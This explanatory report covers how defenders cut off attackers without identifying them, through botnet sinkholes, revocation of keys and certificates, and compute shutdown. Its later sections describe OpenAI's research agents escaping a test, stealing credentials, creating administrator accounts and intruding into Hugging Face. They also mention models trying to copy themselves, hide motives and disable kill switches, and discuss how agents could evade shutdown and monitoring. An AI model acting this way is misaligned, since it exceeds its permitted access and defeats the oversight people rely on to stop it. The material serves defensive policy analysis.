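A botnet is a group of infected computers, or bots, under one attacker's control. The simplest bots carry the internet address of their command server. One version of PlugX, a spying tool that spreads on USB drives, contacted a single address. Researchers took over that address in September 2023, as Aimé and Meslay recount in *Unplugging PlugX* (2024). They paid $7 for it, according to The Record's *PlugX malware infections more than 170 countries*.

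Other bots look up a domain name, so the attacker can point the name at a new server whenever the old one goes down. This makes the name the weak point. Defenders can register it if the attacker has let it lapse, or ask the registry (the organization that manages all names with a given ending, such as .com) to redirect it.

Many bots calculate a new list of domain names every day so that they don't depend on a single one. The attacker runs the same calculation, registers a handful of the names and waits for the bots to try them. *Encrypted and Covert DNS Queries for Botnets* (2019) describes ordinary blocklists as useless against this, because there are too many names and they keep changing. But every bot contains the calculation, so researchers who reverse-engineer the program can work out next month's names too.

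Bots can also pass files and instructions directly to one another, without a server. According to Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, this is why Sality, a botnet dating from 2003, escaped system-wide disruption for so long. On August 31, 2026, American and European authorities and the security company CrowdStrike used those links to cut off more than 15,000 machines from the botnet. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, describes the operators only as suspected Russians. CrowdStrike had to analyze the malware in great detail and called the operation its most complex botnet takeover.

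### What the logs show

Infected machines keep contacting the sinkholed domain, and the sinkhole records the IP address and time of each connection. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) explains that a sinkholed domain usually hosts nothing else, so almost every visitor is a bot. Internet providers can match the addresses to customers and warn them. The log mostly lists victims, though, and may contain nothing about the attacker.

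Counting infected machines from sinkhole logs is also hard. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) studied the logs of the Conficker botnet's sinkhole, which recorded 223 million different addresses in 2009. Estimates of the number of infected computers that year ranged from five to 13 million. Many providers keep giving their customers new addresses, so one computer can appear many times. The PlugX sinkhole recorded 2.5 million addresses in six months but only 90,000 to 100,000 on a given day, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. The daily figure is probably closer to the number of machines. Counting addresses can also give too low a number, because a whole office can share one address.

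### Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about four weeks earlier. Each day the first version calculated 250 domain names with five endings and tried them every three hours. A second version, released in December, used eight endings. The author could reach the infected computers through any one of the day's names, so defenders had to control all of them.

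Researchers first bought the names themselves. One company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 a day at its own expense, according to Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010). CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) puts the cost at thousands of dollars a day for the foreseeable future. In early February 2009, Microsoft, security researchers, several registries and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, organized what became the Conficker Working Group. ICANN waived its fees. Researchers calculated the lists of names in advance, and the registries either blocked the names or pointed them at sinkholes. By February 12 the group held every name listed for the next ten days, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

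The worm's author responded with Conficker C, which would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, using more than 100 different endings. Most of these endings belonged to individual countries, so ICANN had only weeks to persuade more than 100 registries to help. Some would not block names without a court order, and Piscitello points out that even a one-day delay matters when the list changes daily. The group also had to check for names that already had legitimate owners. One name on the list for March 13 belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of bots could have overwhelmed its website if the airline had not redirected the name to a sinkhole.

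The longer list also made bots harder for the author to reach, because each bot tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day. If bots picked at random, each name had a 1% chance of being on a given bot's list that day. With *k* names registered, the chance of reaching that bot is about 1 − 0.99ᵏ, so the author would have needed about 69 names to reach half the bots in a day. One name that defenders missed could let the author reach every online bot running an earlier version, but only about 1% of those running Conficker C, although those bots could then pass an update to others.

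The group missed two domain names, on March 10 and 17, and more machines upgraded to Conficker C through them. Nearly a million upgraded in all. On April 1 the group blocked the whole list and nothing happened. A week later the author sent out another version through peer-to-peer links, which blocking domain names could not stop. It installed a fake antivirus product and a program for sending spam. The author released no further versions.

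The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group, and nearly all said they had kept the author from controlling the botnet. They were judging their own work, and the April update shows that their control had gaps. The author may also have given up for another reason. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarizes the journalist Mark Bowden's account, in which Conficker grew so large and drew so much attention that its creators found it "too hot to use". The working group contributed to that attention, so it probably deserves some credit either way.

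None of this required knowing who wrote the malware. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to an arrest, but the registries did not wait for a suspect. The author had still not been publicly identified when The Rendon Group wrote its report in 2010. In December 2015, almost seven years after the group started blocking names, a journal with a small, security-cleared readership published an argument that Ukrainian cybercriminals were responsible. Bowden brought that argument to public attention in 2019, though some experts still disagreed with it.

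Cutting off Conficker's author did not clean the infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million were still infected six years later. Some of them also had other malware. National programs to help owners clean their computers had made no visible difference, and the researchers suggest that some internet providers may have thought a botnet without a controller was not worth the trouble.

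### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a $300 ransom, began spreading around the world on May 12, 2017. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, ran a copy on a test machine and saw it contact an unregistered domain. He registered the domain and pointed it at a sinkhole, as he had done with several thousand others over the previous year. Hutchins writes in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) that he expected to track infections and did not yet know what the domain was for.

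The domain turned out to be a kill switch, a mechanism that makes a program stop when someone triggers it. Before doing anything else, WannaCry tried to connect to this domain. If the connection failed, it installed the ransomware and started attacking other computers; otherwise it exited. By registering the domain, Hutchins made the connection succeed for every new copy that could reach it.

Hutchins's team briefly feared that registering the domain had set off the encryption, because a colleague who read the code reported that it had. Hutchins ran the program again and nothing happened. He then changed the test machine's settings so that it could not reach the domain, and the program encrypted the machine's files.

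Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Some sandboxes that researchers use to study malware answer every request for a domain, even if the domain doesn't exist. Malware can therefore be written to quit when it gets a reply from an unregistered domain, because the reply suggests it is running in a sandbox. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) also mentions the theory that the worm's creators wanted a way to stop it if it got out of hand. Defenders could use the check without knowing which explanation was right.

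WannaCry contacted the kill-switch domain once each time it started and received no instructions from it, so the domain was not a command channel, which a bot contacts repeatedly for instructions. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) reports about 727,000 addresses of likely victims in roughly two weeks, and estimates that the switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections from doing damage. That estimate depends on assumptions about how often people restart their computers. The company's figures for the hours before the switch worked are also uncertain. It first wrote that the ransomware had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems, but told Congress that one to two million might have been affected.

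Several groups of machines stayed exposed:

- **Machines that WannaCry had already encrypted.** The switch did not restore their files.
- **Machines behind a proxy**, a server that passes on an organization's web traffic. WannaCry didn't know how to use one, so its check failed and it carried on. Microsoft suggested pointing the name at a server inside the organization.
- **Machines whose administrators had blocked the domain.** Blocking a domain that malware contacts is normally sensible, but here it switched the ransomware back on. Disconnecting a whole office from the internet would have had the same effect if an infected machine was still on the local network.
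- **Unpatched machines.** WannaCry could still break in, even though it then stopped, and so could any other worm using the same flaw.

The switch also worked only on copies that checked that domain. By May 15, Check Point Research had registered a different domain for a new version (*WannaCry*, 2017). Hutchins warned at the time that someone could also remove the check. Other attackers flooded the original domain with traffic to try to knock it offline, which would have let the worm spread again.

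The White House did not blame North Korea until that December, according to a Reuters headline carried by Fortune.

### Keeping control of the channel

Defenders who take over a channel have to keep control of it. In late 2008, before Conficker, the security company FireEye registered the names that a spam botnet called Srizbi used to find new servers. After about two weeks it could no longer afford to continue, and the attackers regained control of their bots. With PlugX, anyone who holds the address that infected machines contact can send them commands, so a careless defender could let another attacker take over the botnet. Conficker's author had prevented this by making bots reject any update without the right digital signature, which also meant that the working group could listen to the bots but not control them.

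Attackers may have channels that defenders have missed. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) found that Dridex, a botnet that authorities sinkholed for 60 days in late 2015, increased its use of malicious servers during that time. The operators may have switched to backup servers. The study also found that takedowns tend to last longer when police physically seize the servers, which requires finding the machines but not necessarily their owner.

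To redirect command traffic, defenders need to understand the channel well and get the cooperation of whoever controls each domain name or address and, in some countries, a court's permission. Knowing who wrote the malware could help them guess the backup channels, and an arrest might stop the author from building another botnet. But defenders can start without knowing who the author is, as the Conficker, WannaCry and Sality cases show.

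### Sinkholing an AI agent

Sinkholes should still work against agents that use conventional command servers. If a hosting company had redirected the addresses of the PaperCut campaign's two servers, the agents would probably have lost access to many of the machines they had broken into, whoever the operator was.

A kill switch like WannaCry's is less likely to help. It worked because every copy of the malware contained the same check and acted on the result. An agent's software may have no such check. If it does, defenders would need to get hold of the software to find it, and an agent that can edit its own tools might remove the check. The discussion of shutting down compute covers switches that developers deliberately build into AI systems.

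Losing contact with a controller may not stop an AI agent. After the Conficker Working Group cut Conficker bots off from their controller, the bots kept infecting other computers but could not start anything new. An agent can, because it has a goal and can make new plans to reach it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, nobody was sending OpenAI's agents orders that a sinkhole could have intercepted. Blocking their message board would have made it harder for them to share discoveries, but each agent could have kept working alone.

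An agent that uses a hosted model depends on its connection to the vendor. But redirecting the vendor's address would cut off all the vendor's other customers, so in practice the vendor has to close the agent's account. An agent that runs an open-weight model on a machine it has taken over may have no outside connection to redirect.

Agents can also communicate through ordinary websites. OpenAI's agents, for example, stored files in an outside account. Some conventional malware communicates through social networks, but it usually has to look in places its author chose in advance. Defenders can't redirect a whole public website to reach one account on it, so they have to ask the platform to close the account or preserve its contents. Those contents can be more useful than a sinkhole's log of addresses. Investigators learned how OpenAI's agents had divided up their work by reading the messages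 they left.

Closing one account may only send the agents to another. Researchers could calculate where Conficker's bots would look next because the bots followed a formula, but agents that improvise have no formula to extract. They would still have to find each other again, and copies of the same model might well think of the same meeting places. If so, defenders who knew the model could ask it where it would go. This is speculative, but if it worked, identifying the model would make a sinkhole more effective even when the operator remained unknown.

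The account's owner may also be a bystander. Closing the account that OpenAI's agents used could have locked out its rightful owner too. Changing the password and ending open sessions would have removed only the agents.

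## Revoking credentials, certificates and API keys

Revoking a credential means making it stop working before it would expire. The simplest kind of revocation is changing a password and ending the sessions opened with it. Because a credential works for anyone with a copy, a defender needs evidence that a stranger has it or could have it, but doesn't need to know who the stranger is. A key posted on a public website meets that test before anyone misuses it, and so does a password stored on a server that an intruder has controlled. Once a service stops accepting a key, every copy becomes useless, including copies the owner never knew about.

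### Passwords, tokens and live sessions

When someone logs in with a password, most services give their browser or program a session token, a temporary credential it can send instead of the password. Changing the password prevents new logins with the old one but may leave existing tokens working. A defender has to cancel the old password, end every open session, and then give a new password to the rightful user and to any program that relied on the old one. An intruder who still controls a machine that receives the new password can read it, so the defender has to clean or isolate that machine first.

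The intruder may also have used the old credential to make others, as OpenAI's agents did when they created administrator accounts for themselves. Cancelling only the credentials they started with would have left those accounts open. Responders should also keep a record of what they cancel, since two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced helped link the intrusion to OpenAI.

### API keys

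An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to show which customer is calling. Developers often publish keys by mistake in their code. Many keys have a recognizable format (those of the payment company Stripe can begin with "sk_live"), so software can search for them. Because most matches are false alarms or keys that no longer work, the software can then test each one with a harmless request, such as asking Amazon's cloud which account the key belongs to. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services and found roughly two million candidates, of which 1,748 worked.

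GitHub and other code-hosting platforms now scan for leaked keys automatically. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure respond to public leaks by disabling the key, warning its owner, or both. They know which customer the key belongs to, but they don't need to find out who copied it.

Even so, many leaked keys stay valid for a long time. The keys that Demir and colleagues found had been on public websites for an average of 12 months. After the researchers emailed the owners, about half the keys disappeared within two weeks. But removing a key from a web page doesn't revoke it, so anyone who copied it can still use it until the provider cancels it.

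GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 28.6 million new secrets in code published on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. In January 2026 the company retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and 64% still worked. GitGuardian sells tools for managing this problem, but Demir and colleagues' results are consistent with its findings.

GitGuardian's explanation is that companies fear replacing a key will cause an outage. That fear seems reasonable. When GitGuardian analyzed data from 6,943 machines infected by the Shai-Hulud 2 malware, it found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. Revoking a key disables every copy, including the thief's, so any legitimate program that nobody remembered to update stops working.

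Keys for AI services are a growing share of the leaks. GitGuardian counted 1.28 million in 2025, up 81%, including 113,000 for DeepSeek. An agent with a stolen key can use a model at someone else's expense and under someone else's name. The vendor can cancel a key as soon as it appears in public, without waiting for an attack.

### Website certificates

A website's certificate is a signed statement that a name, such as a bank's web address, goes with a particular public key. A certificate authority issues it, and the website proves its identity with the matching private key, which it keeps secret. Cancelling a certificate is harder than cancelling an API key. A provider receives every request made with its API keys and can refuse them, but a browser checks a certificate's signature without contacting the issuer, so the issuer has to inform every browser that might encounter the certificate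 that it has been cancelled.

Issuers originally announced revocations by publishing revocation lists, which contain the serial numbers of cancelled certificates. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, examines one such list with 1,562 entries. The list was valid for nine days, so a browser that had saved a copy could miss a new revocation for more than a week. Whole lists were also too slow to download while a user waited for a page.

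Online status checks were meant to fix this by letting the browser check each certificate with its issuer. But *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) notes that most browsers connect anyway when the issuer's server doesn't respond. This makes the check pointless against an active attacker, who can block the browser's request, as Ristić (2025) explains in *The Slow Death of OCSP*. The responses could also be out of date, since issuers prepared them in advance and let browsers reuse them for about seven days. Chrome stopped using online checks in 2012, and Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, scheduled the shutdown of its status servers for August 2025.

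Browser makers now collect the issuers' revocation lists themselves and send users a condensed version. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, desktop Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and covers all the revocations it can find in public certificate logs. Chrome's list covers about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%. *CRLSets*, from the documentation for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, confirms that the list is partial and says it is mainly for blocking certificates quickly in an emergency. A small company's stolen certificate, once revoked, might therefore stop working in Firefox within a day or so but keep working in Chrome until it expires.

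Owners can revoke a certificate without naming a culprit or even giving a reason. Mozilla says about half of all revocations are made without a stated reason.

A thief with a website's private key may also be able to use it to get the site certified again under a different key before anyone notices the theft, as APNIC describes. Revoking the original certificate would then achieve nothing, and the owner would have to persuade another issuer that the replacement was fraudulent. The thief could repeat this many times, and an AI agent could presumably automate the process.

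### Stuxnet's stolen signing certificates

Software companies sign programs with certificates so that Windows can tell which company a program came from. In 2010 researchers found that Stuxnet installed drivers, programs that normally let Windows control hardware, carrying the signature of Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company. VeriSign, which had issued the certificate, revoked it that July. Researchers soon found another Stuxnet driver, signed with a certificate belonging to JMicron, also a Taiwanese chip company. The security company ESET (2010) matched this certificate to the one in JMicron's genuine driver package, concluded that someone had stolen it, and reported that VeriSign had revoked it too.

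Nobody had established who took the keys. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* suggested that they were taken either by an insider, since both companies had offices in the same science park, or by malware designed to steal certificates. VeriSign could revoke the certificates without knowing which theory was right, because the signed malware already showed that someone was misusing the keys.

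Securelist explained that revoking the certificates stopped the thief from signing new malware with them, but that Windows would still load the Stuxnet drivers already signed, without any warning. Realtek's and JMicron's genuine drivers kept working on their customers' computers for the same reason. Defenders still had to find and block the malicious files.

Revoking Realtek's certificate probably achieved very little, since eWeek's *Malware Stealing Digital Certificates Raises Security Concerns* reports that it had already expired in June. F-Secure noted that JMicron's was valid until July 2012, so revoking it deprived the thief of two more years of signing.

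The JMicron case also shows the danger of revoking only the keys a defender knows about. Softpedia's *New Stuxnet Related Malware Signed Using Certificate from JMicron* reports that the driver's compilation date was July 14, a day before news of Stuxnet broke. Malware authors can fake these dates, but if this one is right, the attacker had a second key before VeriSign revoked the first.

### DigiNotar

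A certificate authority can come under attack, and the remedy may then be to stop trusting everything it has issued. This happened to DigiNotar, a Dutch company, in 2011. *Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT's report on the case (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that an intruder reached DigiNotar's certificate servers on July 1 and issued the first rogue certificate on July 10. The signing keys were in a separate hardware device, and staff had to activate them with smartcards. But an intruder who controlled the servers could use any key already active without stealing it.

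DigiNotar discovered rogue certificates during a routine check on July 19. It revoked the ones it could find, in three batches, and by the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate valid for any site under google.com. In August an attacker used that certificate to intercept the traffic of Google's users, almost all of them in Iran. The attack became public on August 28, when a Gmail user posted about a warning from Chrome, which made an extra check on Google's own certificates. Fox-IT later counted about 300,000 affected IP addresses.

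DigiNotar's online status server had not caught the certificate either. These servers normally return "good" unless a certificate's serial number is on the list of revoked ones, so a rogue certificate that the company didn't know about would pass. On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar set its server to report any serial number missing from the company's records as revoked. This might still have missed some rogue certificates, because the intruder could have given them the same serial numbers as genuine ones.

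Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not say whether there were more. DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, concluded in *Operation Black Tulip* that the only remedy was to remove from all browsers DigiNotar's root certificate, on which trust in its other certificates depended. Removal was not enough, because a browser could still accept DigiNotar's certificates if another issuer had vouched for them. Mozilla (2011) therefore released a second update that made Firefox explicitly reject them.

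Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for the removal. DigiNotar had known about some of the fraudulent certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, nobody knew how many existed, and people were already using them in attacks. The attacker's identity is not one of the reasons. DigiNotar formally reported the intrusion to the police on September 5, two days after the Dutch government had publicly withdrawn its trust. Investigators had seen hints of an Iranian connection since July, and in its final report a year later, Fox-IT said several traces pointed to someone in Iran but named nobody.

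After a break-in at Comodo, another certificate authority, earlier that year, Mozilla had blocked the fraudulent certificates but kept trusting the company. The same intruder may have been responsible for both attacks, since Fox-IT found a signature on one of DigiNotar's servers that investigators had also seen after the Comodo attack. Mozilla said it treated Comodo differently because Comodo had detected, contained and reported its problem immediately. Comodo's size may also have mattered, since it had about a quarter of the market and removing it would have broken far more websites.

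Removing DigiNotar was disruptive because the Dutch government used its certificates for services that included logging in citizens and registering vehicles and property. Mozilla exempted the government's certificates at the government's request, but withdrew the exemption within days, after an audit found that they weren't safe either. DigiNotar was bankrupt by September 20, but the government certificates were not formally revoked until September 28, and most of the rest not until November 1. Even after that, the tax authority kept using some DigiNotar certificates, having added other protections and accepted the remaining risk.

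### Letting certificates expire sooner

Since revocation is so unreliable, the industry has decided to make certificates expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, approved a reduction in the maximum lifetime of website certificates from 398 days to 47. DigiCert, a large issuer, gives the schedule:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
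|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

Some issuers are moving faster. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says that most of its certificates last 90 days, that it will reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028, and that customers can already choose six-day ones. Certificates for signing software, the kind Stuxnet's creators used, have a separate limit, which CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) lowered from 39 months to 460 days in March 2026.

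APNIC doubts that shorter certificate lifetimes will help much, because attackers do their damage in minutes and a 45-day certificate gives them almost as much opportunity as a 90-day one. That is true of fast attacks, but expiry also works against thefts that nobody has discovered, which revocation can't do, and it doesn't depend on browsers checking a list. The owner has to change the private key at renewal, because certificates are public and a thief who has the old key could otherwise use the renewed certificate too.

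### Credentials issued to AI agents

If ten agents share one key, a defender who suspects one of them has to cut off all ten. *AI Identity* (2026) describes systems that instead give each agent its own certificate or token and record an owner for it. The owner's name can help investigators later, but a defender can cancel the token without it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists reasons to revoke an agent's access, including a leaked credential, an abnormal pattern of requests and signs that someone has planted instructions in the agent's input or memory. A defender can observe all of these without knowing why the agent is misbehaving. The paper also distinguishes suspending an agent from retiring it. Suspension is better when the evidence is weak, because the defender can undo it.

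Another approach is to keep the keys away from the agent. In MiniScope, a system described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an intermediary holds the service's credentials and makes requests for the agent during a session. The agent then has no reusable key to copy or pass to another agent, and a defender can stop it at the intermediary. However, the intermediary would be a valuable target.

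These arrangements let a defender cut off access in several ways:

| What the defender revokes | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A session or temporary token | The agent's current access to a service | The agent's registration, which it may use to get another token |
| One agent's authority over another | Work the second agent does for the first | Work the second agent does for anyone else |
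| The agent's whole identity | Everything that requires its own credentials | Jobs that other services have already accepted |
| A service key held by an intermediary | Every agent's use of that key | Their access to other services |

Agents that create other agents complicate revocation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that one compromised agent can affect a chain of sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should also cancel every credential derived from it, whether or not the agents cooperate. But a sub-agent may be working for several agents. VERA, another system covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one valid authorization remains.

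Even a complete revocation may not stop work already under way. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that has queued a job with another service. Its operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit, but the other service can still run the job. They propose that every service involved refuse actions that depend on the revoked authority. In their tests, which used no outside providers, a scheduled action still went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only revoked authority at the source. The action was blocked when the receiving service also refused it. If a service can't show whether it has stopped, their system reports the result as "indeterminate" rather than assuming success.

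All of this applies to credentials issued to an agent. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face with stolen credentials, and revoking the agents' official credentials would not have affected the stolen ones.

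## Shutting down the computers an AI runs on

Cancelling an agent's credentials leaves the agent running, so responders still have to stop the computers it runs on. To do that, they need to know which workload the agent belongs to, which machines run that workload, and who physically controls those machines. They don't need to know who launched the agent or why. But the less they know about where the agent is running, the more machines they have to switch off, and the more bystanders lose their work.

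### From one process to a whole region

| What to stop | What someone must know | Who can stop it | Innocent work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process (a running program) | The machine and the process | Whoever administers the machine | Little or none |
| An account | Which customer account the AI is using | The AI vendor or cloud provider | Everything else the customer runs on that account |
| Every hosted copy of a model | Which model the AI uses | The developer, and any company that hosts the model for it | The work of all the model's other users |
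| A data center | The building | Its operator, or a government with authority there | The work of every other customer in the building |
| A region's electricity | Roughly where the AI is | Grid operators, probably on a government's orders | Almost everything in the region that needs power |

Stopping a single process does the least damage, but the process may start again. Many companies use software that restarts a program whenever it stops, and an agent can schedule a job that does the same. The administrator has to remove both of these too. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that the most capable systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull."

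If the agent uses a hosted model, responders who can't find its control loop can ask the vendor to suspend the account. Some products let a company choose how much to stop. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the shutdown holds even if the agent tries to evade it, though this presumably covers only credentials the product controls, not any the agent has stolen.

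Disabling every copy of a model requires a complete list of the copies, which even the developer may not have. OpenAI was still finding versions in its research model's family ten days after it started shutting them down.

Cutting power to a data center requires its operator's help, because most data centers have batteries and generators that take over when the grid fails, and cloud providers can automatically move work to another site. An operator willing to help could usually disconnect just the machines the AI runs on and leave the rest running. A full power cut makes more sense when the operator can't tell which machines those are, or when the AI has taken over the software that manages them. In July, OpenAI's agents had full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. If they had used that access to block a shutdown command, staff might have had to unplug the machines.

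An operator who controls all the machines may also still not know which workload to stop. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times, as part of a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their own systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. But the draft is dated July 13, before either company had spoken publicly about the intrusion, so it can't have been the original reason for the bill.

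The bill gives the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down altogether. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

After an incident, the department could order "the covered entity at issue" to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company could appeal but would have to comply in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, so the shutdown shouldn't destroy the evidence investigators need. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

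To issue an order, the department has to know whose system is involved, but not who set it loose. It also has to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which may be harder. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
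- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that the developer or operator did not intend

The last two depend on what someone intended, which investigators often learn late. If a criminal used a model to attack hospitals, lawyers could argue about whether the "operator" had intended the attack. The company could still suspend the criminal's account without waiting for an order.

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and only if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The research model behind most of the attack was never for sale. Covered incidents must also happen outside "structured testing," and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test.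 Arguably, the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The law's coverage could also change, because the bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

As of late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, since otherwise the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A separate Senate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, stalled in September. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can stop.

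### Copies on unknown machines

A developer's off switch works only on copies the developer controls, not on downloaded copies of an open-weight model or stolen weights. An AI might also copy itself. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises this as a difficulty for the bill, and reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch.

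When an AI runs in one known place, responders can trace the address in a victim's logs to the provider that owns it, then to the machine, and then to someone who can turn it off. This tracing fails when copies run on unknown machines. The address may lead only to a bystander, and turning off one copy leaves the others running, with no list of where they are. If there are 20 copies and responders have an independent 95% chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and any copy they miss may be able to make more.

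In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centers, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. The largest models need more memory than a home computer has, which limits where they can run. This protection weakens as developers get the same abilities from smaller models.

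### Keeping track of the chips

The largest models need specialized chips, so a record of where those chips are would give responders a list of places to look. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if the chips become too hard to track. It suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing from large data centers instead.

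Governments could start with sales and shipping records. Barnett and colleagues think there are no technical obstacles to tracking shipments or inspecting data centers. They rate location tracking built into chips much lower, in a category for technologies without working prototypes.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers away. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it can't make itself seem closer. It also needs a secret key so that another machine can't reply for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear whether current chips could protect such a key from someone with physical access. It estimates that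 chips that locate themselves by GPS or cell towers would take two to four years, and they would need antennas.

The US Congress is considering a weaker requirement in the Chip Security Act, which would mandate a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The bill permits location signals, but periodic inspections would also satisfy it. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could move chips before an expected inspection, which seems right.

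The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his claim, summarizing an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Both views could be right, since making a chip report its location is easier than stopping a determined owner from faking the report.

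In early December, negotiators were still deciding whether to include the act in the annual defense bill. On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Even if the act passes, it would do little against a rogue AI. It is meant to catch smugglers, and the version Rehman quotes applies to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not cover chips that stay in the United States. A location record also doesn't show what a chip is running. Responders could learn from it that a building holds 10,000 AI chips, but they would still need the operator to find the right workload.

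### Chips that need a license to run

Chips could instead be designed to stop working unless someone keeps renewing their license. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. A chip with a renewable license doesn't need the signal, because it stops when the license expires.

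In Petrie's design, each chip contains thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, that control essential functions. A block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, usually through the chip's owner. The authority signs a license for that number with a private key, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old license. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and at zero the block stops working. Someone trying to unlock the chip would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of Nvidia's H100 chip.

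The authority could stop a chip without finding it by refusing it a license, but it would have to know which chips to refuse. It could refuse licenses to chips that someone had reported stolen. If the AI had secretly taken over chips in an ordinary company's data center, the company would keep requesting licenses without knowing that the AI was using the chips. Unless the authority could tell which company this was, it would have to refuse licenses to everyone to stop the AI.

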